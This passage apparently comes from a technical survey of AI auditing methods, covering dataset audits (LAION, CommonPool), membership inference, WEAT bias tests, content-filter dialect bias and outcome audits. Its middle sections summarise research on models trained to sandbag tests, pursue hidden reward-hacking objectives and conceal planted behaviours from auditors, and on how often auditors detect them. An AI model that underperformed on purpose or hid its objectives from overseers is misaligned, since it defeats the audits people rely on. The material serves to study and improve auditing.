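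The rate was 0.298 percent in the smaller dataset and 0.344 percent in the larger. Because each sample contained thousands of flagged captions, the margins of error were narrow (0.292 to 0.304 percent and 0.341 to 0.347 percent). The reported increase of "nearly 12%" compares the top of the lower range with the bottom of the higher one. The central estimates differ by about 15 percent, or roughly five more flagged captions in every 10,000.

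Birhane and colleagues conclude that hateful content gets worse as datasets grow. However, LAION also loosened a filter between the two releases, lowering the required similarity between image and caption from 0.30 to 0.28. The researchers mention this as a possible explanation, and comparing the two datasets can't separate the filter's effect from the effect of size.

The rate also depends on what the program classifies as hateful, so a different program could produce a different rate from the same captions. This one gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a caption claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Some people would call that caption hate speech, and others would call it a partisan headline.

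A sample also supports conclusions only about the dataset it came from. If the researchers had applied the top of LAION-400M's range to LAION-2B-en, they would have predicted at most 7.1 million flagged captions, but LAION-2B-en's own sample gave an estimate of at least 7.9 million.

### Why random samples miss rare material

Suppose that a share *p* of a dataset is illegal and an auditor examines *n* random items. The chance of finding nothing illegal is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the auditor does find nothing, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

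(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. A clean sample of 100,000 items is therefore compatible with a prevalence of 3 in 100,000, or about 175,000 illegal items in a dataset of 5.85 billion. This bound assumes that the auditor recognises every illegal item in the sample. If the detector catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 350,000.

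Investigators eventually confirmed 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, or about one entry in 5.8 million. A random sample of 100,000 would have had a 98 percent chance of containing none. An auditor would have needed to sample about 17 million images to have a 95 percent chance of including even one.

A classifier run over the entire dataset would raise about 5.85 million false alarms if it flagged one in every thousand harmless images, and someone would have to find the few thousand real cases among them.

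### Searching for known images

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) where it was most likely to be. He relied largely on hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel is altered, while a perceptual hash stays much the same if the picture is resized. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of abuse images they have identified, so others can check for those images without looking at them.

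Thiel, who was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the search in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. LAION had scored every image for how likely it was to be "not safe for work". Thiel's team sent PhotoDNA the links to high-scoring images. PhotoDNA is a Microsoft service that compares perceptual hashes with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such material, checked the matches. PhotoDNA found 27 matches in the first segment of one part of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

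The team then searched LAION's data, which allows images to be compared by subject as well as by exact appearance, for near neighbours of the confirmed images. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. To find abuse images that were not on any list, the team ran unmatched candidates through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring ones to Canada. OpenAI (2026) has since documented its own classifier for such images. Finally, the team compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's data with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The researchers never viewed the abuse images themselves, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

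The team found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, as 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports. These numbers are minimums. The team chose images that were already suspicious, so nobody can extrapolate to the rest of the dataset as they could from a random sample. About 30 percent of the links the team checked were also dead. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true total was two to five times what they had found.

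LAION (2024) later compared its dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008, and said that this refuted estimates of many thousands. LAION calls the figure an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But it is an upper bound only for images that those organisations knew about, and exact hashes don't match altered copies.

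### Withdrawing and reissuing LAION-5B

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M in December 2023. Repairing them was difficult because, as Thiel told Hendrix, a public record of the deleted links would have been a directory of abuse images. LAION solved this by also removing tens of millions of other links, so that people with old copies can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

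The new version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 with 5.5 billion entries. For one edition, LAION removed 65 million entries that had both an "unsafe" score above 0.95 and suspicious words in their text. For a stricter edition, it lowered the score threshold to 0.45 and removed 176 million. LAION also removed links to private photographs of children reported by Human Rights Watch (2024), which had found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset.

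Withdrawing a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. In late December 2023, Thiel knew of no model that anyone had taken down because of his report, although he thought models caused most of the harm. The report, as 404 Media quotes it, says the abuse images likely had some influence on what models could produce, but it doesn't claim the change was drastic, since a model that has learned about sexual activity and about children separately can combine the two. An inventory of the dataset can't measure that influence.

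### Scaling up a hand count

Many kinds of private information were common enough in CommonPool to turn up in a random sample, but software couldn't count them reliably. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 percent of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries. They extracted the text visible in the images and used Presidio, a Microsoft program, to flag names, addresses and identity numbers in that text and in the captions. Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for account numbers, so the researchers checked its results by eye. The confirmed cases included passports, children's birth certificates and credit cards with their security codes.

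A keyword search for résumés produced 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 still had a working image. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé that wasn't obviously fake. The researchers then looked for each person online and counted only the 168 résumés for which a public profile or news story matched at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year.

The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 résumés in it scale up to an estimated 168,000. A count like this typically varies between random samples by about its square root, here 13. The researchers allowed about two and a half times that much on each side, which gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000 for the full dataset. This is somewhat wider than usual because they were making several estimates at once.

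The reported figure, "at least 136,000", is the bottom of the range, and the real total is probably higher because the keyword search missed some résumés and some real people have no public profile. Scaling up the 805 legible résumés would give about 800,000. The decision about what to count therefore affected the estimate much more than sampling error did.

They estimated the number of images with unblurred faces in a similar way. CommonPool's script blurs any face that a program called SCRFD detects. In a random sample of 100,000 images, Amazon's Rekognition found faces in 1,445 where SCRFD had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and saw real human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or false alarms. Each image in the sample represents 128,000 in the dataset, so they estimated that 100 to 119 million images have unblurred faces. Most of the faces were smaller than 400 square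 pixels, about 20 by 20, so many of these people would be hard to recognise. However, the estimate omits faces that both programs missed.

Blurring also shows how hard it is to predict how a change to the data will affect what a model learns. CommonPool's compilers found that models trained on blurred images could still guess people's race and gender much better than chance. They suspected that the models used other clues or that the blurring had missed some faces. The audit confirmed that some faces had been missed, but not that the missed faces explained the result.

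Other auditors have looked for narrower kinds of private data. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) focuses on pregnancy ultrasounds because "privacy" is too broad to search for all at once. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines scanned documents that tobacco companies had to disclose in lawsuits. The auditors found social security numbers, birth dates and home addresses of employees, job applicants and correspondents. They released a version without these details and, like LAION, avoided publishing a guide to what they had removed. The original documents are still available elsewhere.

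### Duplicates, leaked tests and filters

Earlier research cited by Birhane and colleagues found that nearly 30 percent of the entries in LAION-2B-en, about 700 million, were duplicates. Models are more likely to memorise and reproduce items that appear repeatedly in their training data. Duplicates also make it harder to remove someone's data. Twenty of the 168 résumés in CommonPool appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so deleting one link would have left another.

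Auditors also check whether the training data includes questions from the tests that developers use to judge the model. Suppose that 100 questions from a 1,000-question test have leaked. A model that answers all of those correctly and 60 percent of the others will score 64 percent, which overstates how well it answers unfamiliar questions. Searching for exact copies will miss reworded questions, so auditors need to look for close matches too.

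An audit can also examine the material that compilers discarded. LAION kept an entry only if CLIP, a model that compares images with text, rated the image and caption as similar enough. Knowing Machines found that the highest-rated images tended to contain the words of their captions. Many entries also had ratings close to the threshold, so a slightly different threshold could have changed the dataset considerably.

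Filters can remove too little or too much. LAION's "not safe for work" filter checked only images, and after Birhane and colleagues applied it at the recommended setting, about 0.24 percent of the remaining captions were probably hateful. Some violent captions accompanied inoffensive pictures. Classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets, by contrast, are more likely to label tweets abusive when the tweets are in African-American English. A compiler who filtered captions with such a classifier could remove harmless writing by Black Americans, and an auditor who saw only the finished dataset would not know why it was missing. The auditor therefore needs a sample of what each filter removed, or at least a record of the scores and thresholds.

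### Testing without the data

If a developer won't share its data, outsiders can test whether a model was trained on particular records. *SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) surveys 27 papers on such tests. Most of the methods need only black-box access to the model.

*Membership inference* tests whether a model was trained on a particular example, such as a photograph. It works because models usually make smaller errors on their training data than on new examples. An auditor submits the photograph and records the model's confidence in the correct label. High confidence alone proves little, because some photographs are easy to label, so the auditor can train comparison models, some with the photograph and some without. If the first group averages 97 percent confidence and the second 90, a result of 96 from the audited model suggests that it was trained on the photograph. If both groups average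 99, the test can't show whether it was.

*Dataset inference* combines weak evidence from many records to judge whether a model was trained on them. In one version, the auditor measures how much each record has to change before the model gives a different answer. Records from the training data tend to need larger changes. The auditor compares the owner's records with similar ones that the model can't have seen. If the comparison records are newer or cover different subjects, the test may pick up that difference instead.

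The owner of a dataset can also plant a *watermark* before releasing it. For example, they might add a small pattern to some of the images and label them all "cat". A model that trains on these images learns to associate the pattern with that label. Suppose it is later tested on 100 pictures of other things and calls 70 of them "cat" with the pattern added, but only 2 without it. Coincidence is then not a plausible explanation. This method puts false labels in the data, but other watermarks leave the labels correct. Neither kind can help people whose pictures are already in circulation.

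These methods have to work despite everything a developer does to the data and the model. Du and colleagues divide these changes into three stages, data preparation, training and deployment, and list only one method, FACE-AUDITOR, that its creators had tested against changes at all three. They therefore ran their own tests in five scenarios, two based on ordinary practice and three in which the developer tries to avoid detection. Watermarks that trigger one specific answer worked in all five. In one case, they still worked after training with DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence and adds noise, even though it severely damaged the model's normal performance. But developers can notice and remove these watermarks more easily than ones that only cause wrong answers.

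Most of the surveyed methods were for image classifiers, and Du and colleagues found that researchers had paid too little attention to large language models. Studies also tended to report accuracy without a guaranteed limit on errors, and a court might want that guarantee before accepting a test as proof. Even a perfect test would apply only to records the auditor already had. A job applicant could find out whether the ranking tool's language model was trained on her résumé, but not what else was in the training data.

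## How a pre-trained model and the layers added at deployment are audited

Anyone who can run a pre-trained model can test it, even without its training data. Deciding what counts as a fault is harder, because the same model might summarise medical notes, where inventing details is dangerous, and write bedtime stories, where it is welcome. Before anyone has chosen a use, auditors can examine only general properties: the associations the model has learned, what it can do, what it tends to do, and the internal activity behind its answers. Once a company has built a product around the model, auditors can also measure what each added layer changes.

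### Measuring associations between words

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the word-embedding association test (WEAT), a widely used intrinsic measure of bias, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They applied it to word embeddings made from web text and found biases that psychologists had already measured in people, from a harmless preference for flowers over insects to prejudices about race and gender.

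An auditor chooses two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as two groups of occupations, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as male and female words. (These letters are unrelated to Suresh and Guttag's.) An embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and the similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each target word *w*, the auditor calculates

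*s*(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to the words in *A* − average similarity of *w* to the words in *B*.

The effect size is then

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the target words.

The words in the following example come from longer lists in *Gender bias, social bias, and representation*, a study of seventy years of films, but the similarities are invented.

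| Target word | Similarity to "he", "man" | Similarity to "she", "woman" | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| pilot (*X*) | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| captain (*X*) | 0.45 | 0.35 | +0.10 |
| nurse (*Y*) | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| librarian (*Y*) | 0.38 | 0.43 | −0.05 |

The mean of *s* is 0.15 for *X* and −0.15 for *Y*, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.17, so *d* is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2 for sets of equal size.

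To check whether this could be a coincidence, the auditor reassigns the target words to the two sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words allow six assignments. The original one gives the largest difference, so the probability is one in six, which is far too high to rule out chance. The film study's lists have twelve occupations each, which allow about 2.7 million assignments.

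A high *d* also doesn't mean that the associations are strong. If every *s* in the table were a tenth as large, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and *d* would still be 1.8. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. WEAT's result also depends on the auditor's word lists, a weakness that *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models* criticises. *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* describes a variant that pools the attribute words and runs 100 tests with small sets drawn from the pool, so that no single choice of words decides the result.

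WEAT is still used, but it suits older embeddings better than current language models, in which the numbers for a word change with the sentence around it. Researchers also disagree about whether its scores predict unfair treatment when a model is used.

### What a model can do

In a capability test, the auditor sets tasks with known answers and counts how many the model gets right. The score is a minimum estimate of the model's ability. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, but the auditor may also have asked in the wrong way, or the model may be "sandbagging", which means performing below its ability when tested.

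*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined how well auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. In a game led by the UK's AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models. Two of them did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the ability was there. The other three were benign, though some behaved oddly in ways that could arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models, using test transcripts, different prompts and measurements of internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three benign ones.

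The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correctly answered test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved benign models too, and the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate, and models that the red team trained to underperform may differ from any that do so by accident. Still, the result suggests that an auditor should train a model briefly on the task before measuring what it can do. That works even if the auditor can't tell whether the model was sandbagging, but it requires more access than submitting prompts.

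### The hidden-objective game

Tests of tendencies measure what a model does when several responses are possible, for example whether it flatters users or invents references. Auditors can easily write such a test once they know what to look for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues studied whether auditors could find a tendency that nobody had described to them.

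Researchers trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores were meant to reward. They then trained it on attempts to extract this objective, so that the model would not disclose it when asked. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes success to access to the weights and the training data, and reports that the team that could only send prompts through the public interface failed. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure can't show which of them mattered. One team's failure also can't show that more skilled auditors would have failed with the same access.

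Later auditors have adopted a technique first used in the game. A chat model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation, but an auditor can have it write the user's next message. Training a model not to disclose information mostly affects the assistant's answers, so the user messages it writes can still reveal what its training data was about.

Unlike people who already know the answer, software can play the game again from scratch. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an "investigator" agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out an audit by itself. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of its runs. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. The most useful tools were those for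 reading the model's internal activity and for searching the training data by meaning. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so these rates may overstate its ability.

Anthropic built two other agents to test models' tendencies. One writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88 percent of its runs the test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many transcripts it flagged.

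### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single hidden objective is a narrow basis for choosing auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of giving only praise to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model either on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to disclose the behaviour, which produced 56 models.

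This second round of training was necessary because many of the models revealed their behaviour in response to test prompts. Before it, models trained on documents did so in about 51 percent of responses, and those trained on conversations in about 9 percent. The stronger of the two methods reduced these rates to about 2 percent and 1 percent.

An investigator agent then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

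| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of plain text, from many prompts that a second model wrote | 58.0% |
| Invented user messages, produced in the same way | 53.2% |
| Answers with a forced opening, produced in the same way | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Answers after a change to internal activity meant to increase honesty | 22.3% |

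The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but their results depend heavily on the auditor's effort. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these tools, it succeeded no more often than with ordinary chat, partly because it seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

Some tools did harm by distracting the agent. Models with the "honesty" adjustment often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed up these false leads.

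How the models were trained mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a commercial model with a real fault.

The scoring was also generous, since a client given ten suspicions, one of them correct, would still have to find out which one. Every model in the collection had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model. The blue team in the sandbagging game made that mistake three times out of three. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

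### Reading the model's internal activity

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Auditors can make them readable in several ways. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks them down into features that tend to correspond to recognisable subjects, such as regulation or cakes. The *logit lens* shows which words the model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together, one to describe the activations in words and the other to reconstruct them from the description.

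These methods can work very well on planted behaviours. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with three planted objectives, one of them to promote a fictional dessert brand, "Lunaria Mousse". The method looks for activity that can't be explained by features the model shares with a panel of reference models. In all six paired runs, the feature for the planted objective ranked first. But the ranking compared texts that displayed the objective with texts that didn't, and an auditor who can already tell them apart knows much of what the audit is meant to discover.

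Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to which tools are useful. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the usual training can damage the test models in other ways. One published set had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and some models didn't explain an answer when asked. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the test models by a gentler method, and the logit lens became more useful on those whose general abilities recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, it also worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original. A tool can therefore do badly because the test model is damaged. Training can also leave an obvious trace that makes a tool look better than it is.

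In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that had arisen by themselves, rather than planting them. For example, when the model Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers replaced the misleading parameter names with a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

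They then asked an agent to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change such behaviours. Some versions of the agent saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

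This suggests that the successes in the auditing games may not carry over to faults that nobody planted. It doesn't contradict those successes, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden goal. An auditor who wants to know whether part of a prompt caused a behaviour can find out with less effort by removing that part and running the model again. Auditors can study the layers added at deployment in the same way.

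### What deployment adds

A company that builds a product from a language model adds other components to it, each of which can introduce or hide a fault.

| Layer | What it does in the ranking tool | A comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapts the model to past applications | Score the same résumés before and after |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions with every request | Remove one instruction |
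| Retrieval | Looks up documents, such as a job specification, for the model to use | Withhold the documents |
| Tools | Let the model run other programs, such as a web search | Switch off the search |
| Content filter | Blocks certain inputs or outputs | Switch off the filter |
| Decision threshold | Rejects applicants below a score | Apply two thresholds to the same scores |
| Interface | Orders the applicants and divides them into pages | Show recruiters two layouts |
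| Human reviewers | Choose whom to interview | Compare their choices with the tool's ranking |

Most of these comparisons use a paired test. The auditor runs the same inputs with a layer on and with it off, keeps the model and the other layers fixed, and attributes the difference to that layer. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a model whose system prompt told it to respond with "NO other text" invented a file name for a tool it was using. Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing, so a test of the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

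A language model's output is usually partly random, so one answer with the layer on and one with it off may differ by chance. Auditors can fix the random numbers that the model uses, or run each input many times and compare how often each kind of answer appears. Fine-tuning alters the model itself, so auditors compare the original and fine-tuned versions on the same inputs. The paired test can also mislead when layers overlap. For example, if two filters block the same requests, switching off only one will appear to make no difference.

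### A filter and two dialects

Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 requests for a chatbot, 200 harmful and 800 harmless, and words each one in two dialects without changing its meaning. The auditor submits all 2,000 versions with the content filter off, then again with it on.

| | Dialect A, filter off | Dialect A, filter on | Dialect B, filter off | Dialect B, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, of 200 | 60 | 15 | 60 | 12 |
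| Harmless requests refused or blocked, of 800 | 24 (3%) | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) | 120 (15%) |

The filter reduces harmful answers from 120 to 27, but it also blocks an extra 2 percent of harmless requests in dialect A and an extra 10 percent in dialect B. Reporting only the drop in harmful answers would make the filter look like a success and hide this difference. With the filter on, harmless requests in dialect B are 10 percentage points more likely to be refused than those in dialect A. The model accounts for 2 of those points, which were present with the filter off, and the filter adds the other 8.

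Because each request exists in both dialects, the auditor can also count the requests that failed in only one. Suppose that with the filter on, 90 harmless requests failed only in dialect B and 10 failed only in dialect A. If dialect made no difference, these 100 would split about evenly, and a split of 90 to 10 would be extremely unlikely. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran a test of this kind on image generation. They took 4,616 prompts in Standard American English, about half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one in five other varieties of English. They ran the prompts through three text filters and also used them to generate images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, with and without two built-in safeguards. They generated the images for each pair of prompts from the same random starting point.

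Without safeguards, the generator treated the dialects similarly, and dialect changed each of the two main automated harm scores by less than 2 points. The gaps appeared in the text filters, and their direction varied. The NSFW-T filter wrongly flagged 15.6 percent of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4 percent in African American English and 43.8 percent in Chicano English, but only 8.0 percent in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service rarely flagged harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught fewer harmful prompts in some dialects, with 25.4 percent caught in Jamaican English compared with 30.0 percent in standard English. Speakers of a dialect can therefore have harmless requests blocked by one filter and get less protection from another.

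To test whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by an embedding model. The errors changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate by less than half a percentage point, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the gap.

The two safeguards built into the image generator also differed. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the prompt, appeared to distort 20 percent of harmless images for standard English and 40 to 50 percent for the other dialects. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image away from harmful content as it forms, distorted under 1 percent in every dialect, but it also prevented much less harm. Of the dialect images that were harmful without a safeguard, 54 to 88 percent were still harmful with Safe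 Latent Diffusion, depending on the dialect and the measure, compared with 1 to 15 percent with PromptGuard. A safeguard that seldom intervenes will tend to treat speakers of every dialect alike, so an auditor has to report both how often it distorts harmless images and how much harm it prevents.

No native speakers checked the rewritten prompts, and software evaluated the images. A harmless change of style can also cause the drop in similarity that was counted as distortion. The size of the gaps is therefore less certain than their location in the text filters.

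### Faults inside the filter

A filter is usually a trained model with its own dataset, so auditors can examine its stages too. Kim and colleagues trained a new filter only on standard English, and its false-alarm rate on the other dialects differed from its rate on standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. When they trained it on equal amounts of all six varieties, the gap disappeared on their test prompts. Labels can cause the same problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment in which people were less likely to label a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect.

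Some filters combine a trained model with a list of banned words, and auditors can switch off one part to see how much the other blocks. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) describes such a test on the streaming service Twitch, in which researchers turned off the relevant category of the adjustable filter and recorded which hateful messages Twitch still blocked. A fixed list that seemed to target one notorious slur accounted for 37.4 percent of the successful blocks of hate speech about Black people, compared with 6.1 percent for Jewish people and 8.6 percent for Muslims. Success in blocking hate speech about Black people therefore depended partly on the messages containing a particular word.

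A deployed filter is still worth testing when the training data has already been filtered. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports on 257,210 sentences that no training-data filter had flagged. Three filters designed for deployed models classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them (1.5 to 4.2 percent) as unsafe. Many of these concerned privacy, intellectual property or politics, which the training-data filters did not target.

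### When a layer changes

The results of a paired test apply to the versions that the auditor tested. The vendor of the ranking tool can rewrite the tool's system prompt in an afternoon, and the company that supplies its language model may replace the model without changing its web address. Either change could alter how the filter and the model work together, even if the filter stays the same.

Replacing one filter with another can matter even more. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compares how moderation systems treat posts in which people reclaim slurs used against them. The systems differed so much that whether a post was suppressed depended more on which supplier's system the platform used than on the platform's stated policy. A platform that changed supplier would need a new audit, even if its written rules stayed the same.

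Auditors can make an audit easier to repeat by recording the exact version and settings of every layer and keeping the paired inputs. They also need some inputs that the vendor has never seen. Otherwise, the vendor could adjust the filter to pass the old test, and the second audit would measure how well the filter had been fitted to those requests.

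## The case for testing the finished system by its outcomes

Supporters of end-to-end audits want auditors to examine the decisions people make with a system, because those decisions are what cause harm. If women get fewer interviews through the ranking tool than equally qualified men, the tool is unfair to them, however good its datasheet is. A fault in the training data is less urgent when there is no such gap.

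Medicine largely tests treatments by their outcomes. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders point out in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* that success in the laboratory is only a step towards approval, and that many products then fail in clinical trials. Regulators can approve a drug because patients who took it did better than patients who didn't, even if nobody fully understands how it works. An outcome audit likewise doesn't require knowing the cause. An auditor who finds that the tool selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women doesn't have to know whether the label, the language model or the page layout is responsible. Those percentages also include the effects of faults that nobody has thought of.

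The auditor often needs no cooperation either. For example, they can test a hiring system by applying for jobs through the form that the public uses.

Outcome standards also leave developers free to choose how to comply. A rule that hiring data must include as many women as men would require the ranking tool's vendor to collect more data, even if the label caused the disparity. A rule about who gets interviews would let the vendor change the label, the threshold or the number of applicants on a page. It would also still make sense if developers built models in a completely different way.

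Finally, outcomes reflect what users and institutions do with a system, such as when a recruiter reads only the first page. Galdon Clavell warns that auditors can find a model harmful in use even if it was highly accurate in development. Vadlamani and colleagues add that a system can fail because of how its parts fit together, even when no single model is at fault.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

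Suppose a researcher wants to know whether employers who use the ranking tool treat women's applications differently. She writes several hundred realistic résumés and makes two versions of each, with small differences in wording and layout so that recruiters won't notice the duplication. For each pair, she tosses a coin to decide which version gets a man's name and which a woman's. She sends both to the same vacancy, a few days apart and in random order, and records which ones lead to an interview. She compares the results for men's and women's names with McNemar's test, as in the dialect example.

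An auditor who submits test applications to the scoring model learns about the model. If she sends them to employers, the results also reflect the employers' thresholds and their recruiters' decisions.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests AI agents on matched pairs of cases that differ only in the name, so if the decision changes within a pair, the name caused the change. It treats this as evidence about how a system decides, which is different from an impact ratio. It also measures effects that a yes-or-no decision can hide, such as a lower score that still clears the threshold, a higher interest rate on an approved loan, or a request for more evidence about candidates from one group.

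A matched-pair test and an impact ratio can give different results and both be correct. If the ranking tool marks down career breaks, two matched résumés with the same break will get the same low score, and the paired test will show no difference. But if more women than men have taken breaks, the impact ratio among real applicants will fall below 1. The paired test can also show a difference that the impact ratio doesn't, when a tool penalises women's names but the women who apply are better qualified than the men. Names can also suggest age, class or religion, so a careful tester uses many names for each group.

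### Test accounts and donated data

Some systems respond to months of a person's behaviour, which a pair of résumés can't imitate. To audit a website that recommends vacancies, an auditor can write software that operates test accounts differing only in stated sex. Each account starts in a clean browser with the same location, age and work history. The software runs the same searches from every account at the same times and records which vacancies the site recommends to each.

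Recommendations also vary by chance, so the auditor needs some identical accounts. Suppose two identical accounts typically share 80 of 100 recommendations, while accounts of different sexes share 65. The auditor has to explain only the extra difference of 15, for example by comparing the salaries of the recommended jobs. The sample size is the number of accounts, because the recommendations to one account influence each other. Ten accounts with 1,000 recommendations each are much closer to ten observations than to 10,000. Researchers have also adapted such experiments to isolate a single stage of online advertising systems.

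Real users can also supply data. Volunteers install a browser extension that records what a site shows them, or they use their right under European law to get a copy of their personal data and give it to the auditor. The auditor removes identifying details, compares the volunteers with all the site's users, and gives more weight to people from groups under-represented among the volunteers.

Donated data can reveal problems that no tester would have thought to look for. But men and women who donate data differ in their experience and their searches, so a gap between them doesn't show that the site treats them differently because of their sex. People who already suspect unfair treatment may also be more likely to volunteer. An auditor can use donated data to find a possible problem and then create test accounts to check whether the suspected attribute causes it.

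### Comparing decisions with what happened later

An employer can compare the ranking tool's scores with how well people do the job a year later. The most informative comparison is between people who only just cleared the hiring threshold. If the women among them do the job better than the men, the tool probably underrated women. Comparing the averages of everyone hired could mislead, because one group might include more people who were far above the threshold.

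The employer still doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed. It could interview a random 5 percent of the applicants below the threshold, hire the suitable ones, and count each as representing 20 applicants below the threshold. This would cost money, but without an experiment like this the employer has to guess how many good applicants the tool rejects. A court would find it much harder to release defendants at random to see who reoffends.

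### How many cases are enough

All these methods require enough cases. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the impact ratio with a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.80. Even if the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time.

Before collecting data, an auditor can calculate how many people from each group to include:

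*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

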